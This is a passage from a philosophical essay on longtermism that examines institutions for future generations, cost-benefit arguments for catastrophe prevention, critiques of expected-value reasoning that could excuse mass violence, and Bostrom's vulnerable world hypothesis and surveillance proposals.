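The case for permanence and insulation is harder to dismiss, since an agency that might close next year will struggle to run a 50-year programme. Democracies already use both in moderation. Members of the US Federal Reserve's board serve terms of up to 14 years, and Supreme Court justices serve for life. Neither group faces election, but Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve's mandate by ordinary law, and a constitutional amendment can overturn the Court's rulings. Some entrenchment is even stronger than the 90% rule that Gregory and Maheshwari imagine. For example, the treaties that set the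 European Central Bank's main task can change only if every EU member state agrees.

Gregory and Maheshwari themselves mention the Court and the Federal Reserve, and answer that democratic choice would become impossible if every institution needed for longtermism were as permanent as these. That may be true, but it is an objection to the number and power of such institutions. It doesn't show that a single protected agency for pandemic prevention would be undemocratic.

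The comparison with central banks also has a weakness that supports Gregory and Maheshwari's argument. Voters can see within a few years whether a central bank has controlled inflation, and courts hear complaints from living people. An agency that claims to protect people in the year 3000 could fail without anyone finding out. It therefore needs closer supervision than a central bank, so a longtermist who wants to give it the same independence would have to explain what would replace the missing evidence.

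Democratic ideas can also support protecting the future. Fritsch, in *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*, argues that democracy involves taking turns at ruling, which commits democrats to leaving later generations a fair turn. On this view, voters who risk extinction to save money also put later generations' turn at risk. Gregory and Maheshwari's fourth feature supports the same conclusion, since nothing closes off future choices as completely as extinction. But a duty to leave later generations a turn does not by itself give an official the right to speak for them.

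### Four bodies that already exist or existed

Israel created a Commission for Future Generations by law in March 2001. According to the World Future Council (2016), a parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, and the Speaker appointed him. He could initiate bills and, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), examine bills and secondary legislation for harm to future generations and attach his opinion to them. His most important power was probably the right to enough time to prepare that opinion, which let him delay a bill. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)* reports the World Future Council's view that this amounted to an informal veto, presumably because a well-timed delay can kill a bill. The commission closed in 2006 after one term,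 and Shoham had no successor.

Hungary's parliament created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2007, after lobbying by the environmental group Védegylet, and elected the first one in May 2008. Converge reports that he soon had an office of about 40 people. According to an OECD presentation, the original idea covered social and children's rights and oversight of companies, but parliament settled on a narrower post, an environmental ombudsman who dealt mainly with the state. He could intervene to suspend official decisions that might cause irreversible environmental damage. Tóth Ambrusné (2010), in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, described his powers as strong, but the office stressed in an interview with The Solutions Journal that it was an advisory body without executive powers.

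In 2012 Hungary's commissioner for future generations lost his separate office and became a deputy to the general human rights ombudsman. The deputy keeps some special powers, as Bándi notes in *Interests of Future Generations, Environmental Protection and the Fundamental Law* (2020). According to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, published by the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, these include monitoring proposed laws, suggesting constitutional challenges and initiating intervention in environmental court cases.

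John and MacAskill take the Israeli and Hungarian cases as signs that bodies with vetoes or similar powers are still too partisan to survive an election cycle. Israel fits this claim fairly well, although its commissioner had no formal veto. Hungary fits less well, because the reform followed a new constitution that merged several ombudsmen into one office, and the role survived with less independence. Both cases support Gregory and Maheshwari's view that politicians can easily weaken a body that isn't entrenched.

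Two weaker bodies have lasted longer. Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary MPs, so voters can remove them. They study long-term trends and prepare parliament's response to the government's report on the future, but they don't usually handle bills and can't block them.

Wales created its Future Generations Commissioner in a 2015 law. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, who can review how public bodies apply the law and make recommendations. A public body must take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for doing something else. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway around Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The cancellation is probably the best-known sign of the commissioner's influence, but the First Minister cited the road's cost and environmental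 damage, and might have cancelled it without the commissioner's opposition.

These four cases suggest that weak bodies last longer, but they are too few to establish a pattern. The US Congress eliminated even its purely advisory Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after the office had produced about 750 studies. There is better evidence that the office was useful than there is for most bodies for future generations. John and MacAskill cite a 1990 study in which 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and an analysis that credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. This record shows that an advisory body can be worth having even though politicians are free to close it, but not that such a body can reduce existential risk.

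### What living voters would already pay for

The conflict matters less if protecting the living would also protect most of the future. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on prevention, even if future generations are given no weight.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the common one of 10% of humanity. Using Ord's estimates for the next century, they combine a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over time, that is about 1.85% per decade.

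They propose a programme of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To put a price on this, they use the *value of a statistical life*, which comes from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. This is about the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. The calculation then runs as follows:

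1. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Cutting its probability by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it by 7% a year reduces it to about $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

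About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and the benefit to them alone, about $517 billion, exceeds the cost. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points. That is a small part of a 1.85% risk, but if the true risk were ten times lower, the programme would have to remove about a third of it to break even. Ord's figure for AI also measures existential risk, which includes catastrophes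 that might not kill 5 billion people, such as permanent loss of control to machines.

Their case for preventing pandemics is more secure, because it doesn't depend on unprecedented events. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures would cost.

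### Going beyond what people will pay

A government that gave overwhelming moral weight to the loss of future generations would go much further. Shulman and Thornley suggest that it might build isolated underground colonies, pay researchers not to develop risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place.

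A reader of the paper points out in *There are clear moral objections against pursuing democratically unacceptable policies* that this definition suggests a practical objection more than a moral one. That seems correct, since in many countries in 1900 a democratic government probably couldn't have sustained full racial equality, but the policy would still have been right. The reader adds that representatives may sometimes reasonably go against public opinion, for example to protect the climate when voters are too short-sighted to pay for it.

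Shulman and Thornley also give moral reasons, which don't depend on the definition. They say longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences and commit to not pushing governments, even in private, beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports. In return, the public would have less reason to fear longtermists, and both groups could support measures that help present and future people. They think longtermists would lose little by this compromise, because the best measures also pass the cost-benefit test and each further measure adds less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would cut the total to 0.5%. A detection system that halved the second would then remove only another 0.25 percentage points.

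Some projects, such as refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild, would do little for people alive today but might help humanity recover. Shulman and Thornley would fund these according to citizens' *altruistic willingness to pay*, meaning what people would give to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists who wanted more spending would have to persuade people to pay more.

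They are optimistic about this persuasion, partly because of the survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber. The share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when the question drew attention to long-term consequences, and to 77% when people were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. But answers that change this much with the question may not reliably predict what people would pay.

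Willingness to pay also differs from an equal vote. An average of $5 could mean that everyone would pay $5, or that one person in 1,000 would pay $5,000 and everyone else nothing. In the second case, 99.9% of voters might reject the refuges if they had to share the cost. Even if a cost-benefit analysis shows that a project is worth its price by this measure, citizens would still be entitled to vote it down.

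## How very large stakes could be used to justify violence

Critics of longtermism fear that people who believe the whole future is at stake could think themselves entitled to kill for it. The extreme example is sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's prospects, a trade that Cremer and Kemp expect voters to refuse. Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill have not proposed anything like this. The example comes from combining several assumptions, and longtermists disagree about some of them.

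### From large numbers to a billion deaths

The argument needs four assumptions:

1. The future could hold an enormous number of good lives.
2. The value of those lives adds up, and a life that hasn't begun counts as much as one already under way.
3. We should multiply the value of an outcome by its probability, however small the probability is.
4. No act is wrong in itself, so the right act is always the one with the highest expected value.

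If all four are true, killing a large number of people would be right whenever it reduced the risk of extinction enough and no option that did less harm would reduce it as much. If the future is large enough, even a tiny reduction would be enough.

Bostrom's 2013 paper contains the best-known numbers. He estimates that computers could one day support at least 10^54 years of human-like experience, or 10^52 lives of a hundred years each. He supposes that this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct and considers reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10^-20). The expected gain is 0.01 × 10^52 × 10^-20, or 10^30 lives.

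Bostrom wrote that the reduction would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. Readers checking the sum in *Help me understand this expected value calculation* found that he had understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. Cremer and Kemp, and the longtermism critic Torres, quote the passage as if it concerned 10^54 people rather than 10^54 years, which would make the answer 10^32 lives. The mistakes don't affect the conclusion, which is a reason to distrust the method. If an error by a factor of ten billion makes no difference, better evidence about the risk probably won't either.

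Dividing a billion lives by the expected size of the future shows how small a reduction in extinction risk would outweigh them.

| Assumption about the future | Expected lives | Reduction in risk that equals a billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill's estimate if humanity stays on Earth | 10^14 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Bostrom's cautious case, a billion people for a billion years | 10^16 | 1 in 10 million |
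| A 1% chance of 10^52 lives | 10^50 | 1 in 10^41 |

Bostrom compared a reduction in risk with *saving* a billion lives, which doesn't imply that anyone may kill a billion people. A doctor who treats five patients instead of one other has not murdered the other. Using Bostrom's comparison to justify mass killing also requires assuming that no act is wrong in itself.

### Torres, Singer, and Cremer and Kemp

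The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, wrote a book defending longtermism before turning against it. In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres argued that longtermism has "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe", and that on Bostrom's figures, sacrificing billions of people would obviously be right. In *Against longtermism*, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

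In *The Hinge of History* (2021), Peter Singer credited Torres with the point that a focus on extinction can make every other problem look trivial and seem to excuse nearly any act that helps humanity survive long enough to settle other planets. He compared this with how Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, and how the Nazis used the goal of a Thousand-Year Reich. He said he wasn't accusing anyone now writing about the long-term future of condoning atrocities, but noted that Marx hadn't foreseen a reign of terror in his name.

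As a utilitarian, Singer can't easily say that some acts are wrong regardless of their results. He recommends measures against extinction that also help people alive now, such as reducing poverty and improving education. The Prindle Institute (2022) uses this suggestion to answer the charge of fanaticism, arguing that a more just and better educated society would be more likely to handle future crises well. Readers of Singer's column doubted that fighting poverty reduces extinction risk as much as work aimed directly at that risk does. If they're right, the interests of present and future people can still conflict.

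One of those readers also thought Singer's comparison would apply to almost any urgent cause, since almost any could attract people willing to kill for it. Someone could have told the young Singer that his concern for billions of farm animals might one day be used to justify violence, and he presumably wouldn't have given up the cause.

Cremer and Kemp make a narrower claim than Torres. They worry that others could easily exploit techno-utopian reasoning to justify atrocities, as Stalin exploited Marx, though they don't think that most people who hold techno-utopian views intend this. An autocrat wouldn't need a valid argument, so refuting the four assumptions would not remove the danger. Longtermism seems distinctive because the benefits it promises are so large and so distant. Nobody alive could check a promise about the next billion years, whereas a ruler who promises to end a famine next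 year will soon have to show results.

### Popper and Berlin on utopia

Karl Popper had given a similar warning in *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture. The utopians he described choose an ideal society first and then judge every political act by whether it brings that society closer. Popper argued that science can't tell us which ideal to choose, so utopians who disagree can't settle the matter with evidence. An ideal society also takes a long time to build, and the work would be wasted if people changed their minds halfway. Utopians therefore have to win over their rivals or crush them. Popper wanted politicians to fight concrete evils such as hunger and disease instead, and he insisted that no generation should be sacrificed for later ones.

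His argument doesn't count against all work on existential risk. A nuclear war that kills everyone is about as concrete as an evil can be, and people can try to prevent it without agreeing on an ideal society. The warning applies much better to somebody who thinks a fair society lasting a billion years on Earth would be a catastrophe. That person has a particular ideal, and the citizens who are content with their fair society are an obstacle to it.

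Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), blamed much of the killing done for great historical ideals on the belief in a final solution, in which all good things fit together. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he described the believers' reasoning. If they could make humanity just, happy and creative for ever, "what could be too high a price to pay for that?" Bostrom's estimates are finite, but so large that almost any sacrifice would still look small in comparison.

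Berlin thought the idea of a final solution was incoherent because genuine values conflict. For example, complete liberty for the strong would destroy the liberty of the weak, so no society could have everything worth having. This objection works well against anyone who promises perfection, but less well against the expected-value argument, because a future with 10^16 decent but imperfect lives would still be worth a great deal if the value of lives adds up. Berlin's more damaging objection is that the victims' deaths are certain, but the ideal they are meant to bring about may never be achieved.

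### Bostrom on striking first

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom defended violence in one hypothetical case. He imagines that a laboratory has built an assembler, a machine that can build a wide range of objects atom by atom. Plans for tiny self-copying robots that could destroy the biosphere may already be on the internet, and the robots are much easier to build than a defence against them. Other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Most countries agree to limit and monitor the technology until a defence is ready, but some refuse.

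Bostrom argues that the other countries should first use persuasion and pressure. If these fail, they should threaten or use force, even against a country that has not attacked anyone. He attaches several conditions:

- Failure to act would lead to existential catastrophe with high probability.
- The force is enough to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, and no greater.
- Compensation may be due to the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for what their leaders did.

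He says that no one should take such a step lightly, but that in this extreme case it is "a responsibility that must not be abrogated".

Torres, writing in the New Statesman, describes this as support for pre-emptive violence to protect our "posthuman" future. In Bostrom's example, however, the states are trying to save the biosphere and everyone in it. The disaster is also highly probable, so the example doesn't depend on giving full weight to tiny probabilities. Someone who cared only about people alive today could accept it as a case of self-defence.

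Torres's reading has some basis, though. In the same paper, Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanently losing the chance to become posthuman. A government about to impose an unbreakable worldwide ban on new technology would threaten such a catastrophe without endangering anyone's life. Bostrom doesn't say that others would be justified in attacking it, and in this passage he speaks of preventing "the destruction of humankind", but someone else could draw that conclusion from his definition.

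Another problem is who decides whether the conditions hold. Bostrom wants public discussion of such cases in advance, partly because democracies find it hard to act before they have seen what is at stake, and waiting to see might be fatal. President George W. Bush used similar reasoning in October 2002, when he said that the United States could not wait for final proof about Iraq's weapons because that proof might come as a mushroom cloud. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. In October 2004 the BBC reported that American-led inspectors had concluded Iraq had no stockpiles of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons before the war. The invasion wouldn't have met Bostrom's conditions, since even a nuclear-armed Iraq could hardly have ended humanity. But it shows that a government can be badly wrong about a danger when it thinks it can't wait for proof.

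Similar proposals have been made about real technology. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, argued in *Time* that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated an international ban on the largest AI training runs. Like Bostrom's example, his argument depends on a high probability of disaster, so the main question is whether disaster is that likely.

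### Rights as limits on action

The simplest way to block the argument for a billion deaths is to hold that good results can't justify some acts. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, meaning limits on how people may pursue their goals. On this view, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. For the same reason, the number of future people can't justify killing a billion present ones.

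But few philosophers think rights are absolute, and Nozick himself left open whether people may violate them to avoid a catastrophe. Under a strict rule that permits killing one innocent person only to save at least a million others, killing a billion would require saving at least 10^15 lives. If the future holds 10^50 expected lives, reducing extinction risk by 1 in 10^35 would save that many in expectation. Someone who thinks rights can give way therefore needs another safeguard, such as Bostrom's requirement that catastrophe be likely if nobody acts.

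One reader discussing Singer's column argued that failing to act can be an atrocity too, citing rich countries' failure to intervene in the Rwandan genocide. Another replied that people can have a duty to prevent atrocities and an overriding duty not to commit one, even to prevent something worse. These duties seem compatible, and together they would still require large efforts to prevent extinction but rule out mass killing as a method.

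Whether moral uncertainty favours restraint depends on how people deal with it. One method multiplies the value each theory assigns to an act by one's confidence in the theory and adds the results. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a theory that treats killing a billion people as equivalent to losing a trillion lives, and 1% confident in total utilitarianism. If the future holds 10^50 expected lives and the killing would reduce extinction risk by one in a billion, the utilitarian gain is 0.01 × 10^50 × 10^-9, or 10^39 lives, against a loss of about a trillion. The theory this person thinks is almost certainly false would therefore determine the result. Cremer and Kemp note that such methods tend to favour total utilitarianism when future populations are large. Bostrom and Ord have suggested a "moral parliament" instead, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's confidence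 in it. The theory that forbids the killing would have 99% of the delegates and should win easily.

Another way to resist this argument is to deny that creating happy people is good in the way that helping existing people is. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists this view among the existing objections to longtermism. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill about 8 billion people. But if only those deaths counted, killing a billion people would save more lives than it took only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 12.5 percentage points.

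### Tiny probabilities

Bostrom himself described the trouble with tiny probabilities in a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if he decides by expected value, even a minuscule chance that the stranger is telling the truth means he should hand over the wallet. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for letting tiny probabilities of enormous gains dominate a decision.

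It's hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose you are certain to save 1,000 people, and someone offers to multiply your chance of success by 0.99 and the number of people saved by a million. Most people would accept. After 1,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is only about 1 in 23,000, and after 5,000 it is less than 1 in 10^21. Anyone who thinks it's foolish to accept such odds has to refuse one of the trades, even though it looks much like the ones before it.

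Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility test or a probability threshold below which people wouldn't act on a risk. But a threshold can mislead when a small risk recurs. If a laboratory has a 1 in 2 million chance of a disastrous leak each day, we might ignore the daily risk, even though the chance over 30 years is about 0.5%. Whoever applied the threshold would have to add up the daily risks first, and it isn't always obvious which risks should be added together.

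Whether to act on a probability should probably depend more on the quality of the evidence for it than on its size. The chance of winning a lottery may be tiny, but we can calculate it. Nobody can tell whether killing a billion people would reduce extinction risk by 1 in 10^41 or increase it by the same amount.

The killing could easily raise the risk of extinction. On the estimate of 10^14 future lives, killing a billion people would have to reduce that risk by at least 1 in 100,000 to save as many lives as it took, in expectation. Suppose a group is sure its plan would achieve exactly this reduction, but has overlooked a 1% chance that the killings start a conflict that raises extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. The expected increase is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which cancels the whole benefit and leaves a billion people dead. Murdering an eighth of humanity would surely carry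 more than a 1% chance of starting such a conflict.

Even utilitarians have a reason to follow a firm rule against mass killing, because people who conclude that they have found an exception are much more likely to be wrong than right, and they may have no chance to correct their mistake.

### What a safer century is worth

Thorstad challenges the assumption that reducing risk today secures a vast future. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a simple model that he attributes to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The value of reducing the risk in this century follows in four steps:

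1. Humanity's chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, its chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v(1 − r)/r.
2. Suppose some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr.
3. If humanity survives, it gains the value of this century, v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these are worth v/r.
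4. The action therefore adds fr × v/r, which is fv.

Even removing all of this century's risk would add only v, the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. When the risk is high, reducing it is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can expect a shorter future. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose a century is worth about 10 billion lives. Killing a billion people would then destroy about a tenth of v, the value of a century. To justify that under the model, the killing would have to remove more than a tenth of the century's risk, for instance by cutting the risk from 20% to below 18%. A reduction of 1 in 10^41 wouldn't come close to justifying even one death. The model removes the argument's most alarming feature, that a minute reduction in risk could outweigh a massacre. But it's no substitute for rights, because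 somebody who believed that an attack would remove a fifth of the risk could still use the model to defend the attack.

Thorstad also tries assumptions more favourable to longtermism. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v, where v is the value of this century. In the simple model, where every century is worth v, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would still be worth only five-ninths of v.

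The result reverses if risk is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there, which Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. Surviving this century then leads to a future worth about 10,000v, and reducing this century's risk by a fraction f adds about 2,000fv. A reduction from 20% to 19.999% would be worth about as much as a billion lives. Ord's hope of lasting existential security depends on such a fall in risk. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis lacks good support. Its defenders need to explain what would keep the risk so low for so long, and one proposed answer is worldwide surveillance.

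In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's cautious example of 10^16 lives. Bostrom assumes that a seemingly trivial reduction in existential risk, one millionth of one percentage point, gives humanity an extra chance of surviving for the full billion years. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk below about 2 in a million in every century, which is about 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century.

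He also rechecks a published estimate that a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes would cost between $0.125 and $5 for each year of life saved. The estimate ignored other causes of extinction and assumed that the programme would reduce biological risk in every future century. If the total extinction risk is 20% per century and the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. The corrected estimate might change how a charity spends its money, but nobody should kill people because of a calculation that can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

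### What longtermists say and what people have done

Leading longtermists explicitly reject harmful means. Ord warns in *The Precipice* that people feel entitled to do whatever it takes when a great deal is at stake, and says we must never give in to this temptation. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill says that naive calculations in favour of harmful acts are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would have the best results. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Greaves and MacAskill, applies its argument about what people ought to do only to choices that involve no serious side constraints. Bostrom proposes maximising the probability of avoiding existential disaster, but calls this "at best" a rule of thumb because there are other moral objectives.

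These statements reject the assumption on which the argument for a billion deaths depends. Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but in the original the sentence begins "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom is describing what standard utilitarianism implies, and he doesn't endorse it there.

However, the reasons behind the statements differ in strength. Ord says that a single person acting without integrity could discredit the whole cause. That is a good reason to behave well in public, but someone who expected never to be caught might ignore it. Greaves and MacAskill's restriction applies whether or not anyone is caught, though they leave open whether high enough stakes could override constraints.

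A person can also hold a theory without sharing its leading defenders' scruples. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave heavily to longtermist causes. In 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding customers and investors. His former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think utilitarians could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". She also said he would accept a coin toss in which losing would destroy the world, if winning would make it more than twice as good. The world would have less than one chance in 1,000 of surviving ten such tosses. His crimes weren't violent, and the testimony can't show that his philosophy caused them, but he seems to have accepted both expected-value reasoning about enormous stakes and the view that no act is wrong in itself.

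People have also killed to prevent a catastrophe without being longtermists. In 1998, Ted Kaczynski pleaded guilty in a US federal court to bombings that had killed three people. In an essay that *The Washington Post* published in 1995, he argued that industrial society was a disaster for humanity. He admitted that its collapse would cause great suffering, but thought it was better to bring it down soon because a later collapse would be worse. He made no estimate of how many people the future might hold, and he wanted to end technological progress rather than complete it. But he too accepted certain deaths now to avoid a disaster that only he and a few others were sure would come.

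## How prevention could restrict freedom

Ted Kaczynski could kill only a few people with his home-made bombs. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if one angry person could destroy a city, and what governments would have to do to prevent such an attack. One measure he considers is constant surveillance of everyone. Constant surveillance wouldn't break a rule against killing innocent people, but it would take away freedoms that most democracies protect.

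### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than good policy.

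Nuclear weapons are Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the bomb. If it had taken only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, governments couldn't have eliminated the materials. Hardly anyone wants to blow up a city, but a few people would have done it.

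The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- *Limited preventive policing*: States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
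- *Limited global governance*: States have no reliable way to solve shared problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- *Diverse motives*: Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. He set the threshold below existential catastrophe because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent destruction on this scale.

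He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to cause it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Ordinary emissions that warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees |
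| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, unaware of a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

The Trinity test could have belonged to more than one of Bostrom's types. He imagines that the physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to rule it out. They might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and rivalry between states would then have been as much to blame as bad luck. He also shows that careful experts can be badly wrong. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, and the explosion reached 15 megatons.

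### From black balls to constant surveillance

One way to protect against catastrophe without more policing or a world authority is to stop developing technology, but Bostrom thinks this is not enough. Ending nearly all invention everywhere would be unrealistic, he argues, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing down especially dangerous work, such as developing cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and speeding up protective work, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks. This gains time, but it doesn't solve the problem if defence remains much harder than attack.

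The other is to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. He guesses that halving this "apocalyptic residual" would cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. Suppose one user could kill anywhere from a million people to all 8 billion, and each tenfold step in between is equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then saves civilisation only if all of them could have devastated it but half could not. That is true only within a single doubling of the weapon's power, which accounts for about 8% of the probability.

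Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficiently effective policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and software and human overseers monitor the officers. At $140 per person, watching 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

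The system would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the punishment, which means at least 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 people each tried to release a pathogen that could kill billions, and the system had a 99.99% chance of stopping each attempt, it would have only about a 45% chance of stopping them all. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would also flag 8 million innocent people, or about 1,000 for every real attacker. Bostrom expects that once attackers had destroyed a few major cities, the public would strongly support jailing 100 innocent people for each genuine plotter.

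Policing at home doesn't help when states themselves are the danger, or when one state refuses to police its people. Bostrom says that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to lack the necessary controls, even if its constitution protected privacy. He concludes that a general solution also needs global governance strong enough to compel states. The hypothesis would allow one dominant superpower to compel them, and doesn't require it to use "only fully legitimate means". Citizens who had voted to keep their privacy might then lose it to a foreign government they couldn't remove.

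As in his argument for striking first, he thinks waiting could be fatal. A laboratory might publish a result that let anyone cause mass destruction within days, but a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to switch it on. To reduce the danger, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to all give permission before the system runs, and letting officials see only what they legitimately need.

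### Does Bostrom recommend it?

Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom argues that extreme surveillance is needed, and they call it his "preferred solution". Some readers think this misrepresents him, and much of his text supports them. Bostrom says it is an open question whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress".

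Cremer and Kemp don't read Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" as a mere thought experiment. They note in a footnote that he published it in a policy journal and promoted the idea in a magazine article, a podcast and a TED talk with over 2.5 million views. The paper opens with a box of policy implications, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction in everyone's hands "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the invention arrives. Near the end, he tells readers who can influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes may be the only way to achieve general protection.

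"Preferred solution" is still an overstatement. The same box also contains narrower recommendations, such as background checks for laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people don't need their own machines. Cremer and Kemp also say that he dismisses discontinuing *certain* technologies as "hardly realistic". They are quoting the magazine version, but in the journal version he uses those words about ending *all* technological development, and then supports giving up particularly dangerous research.

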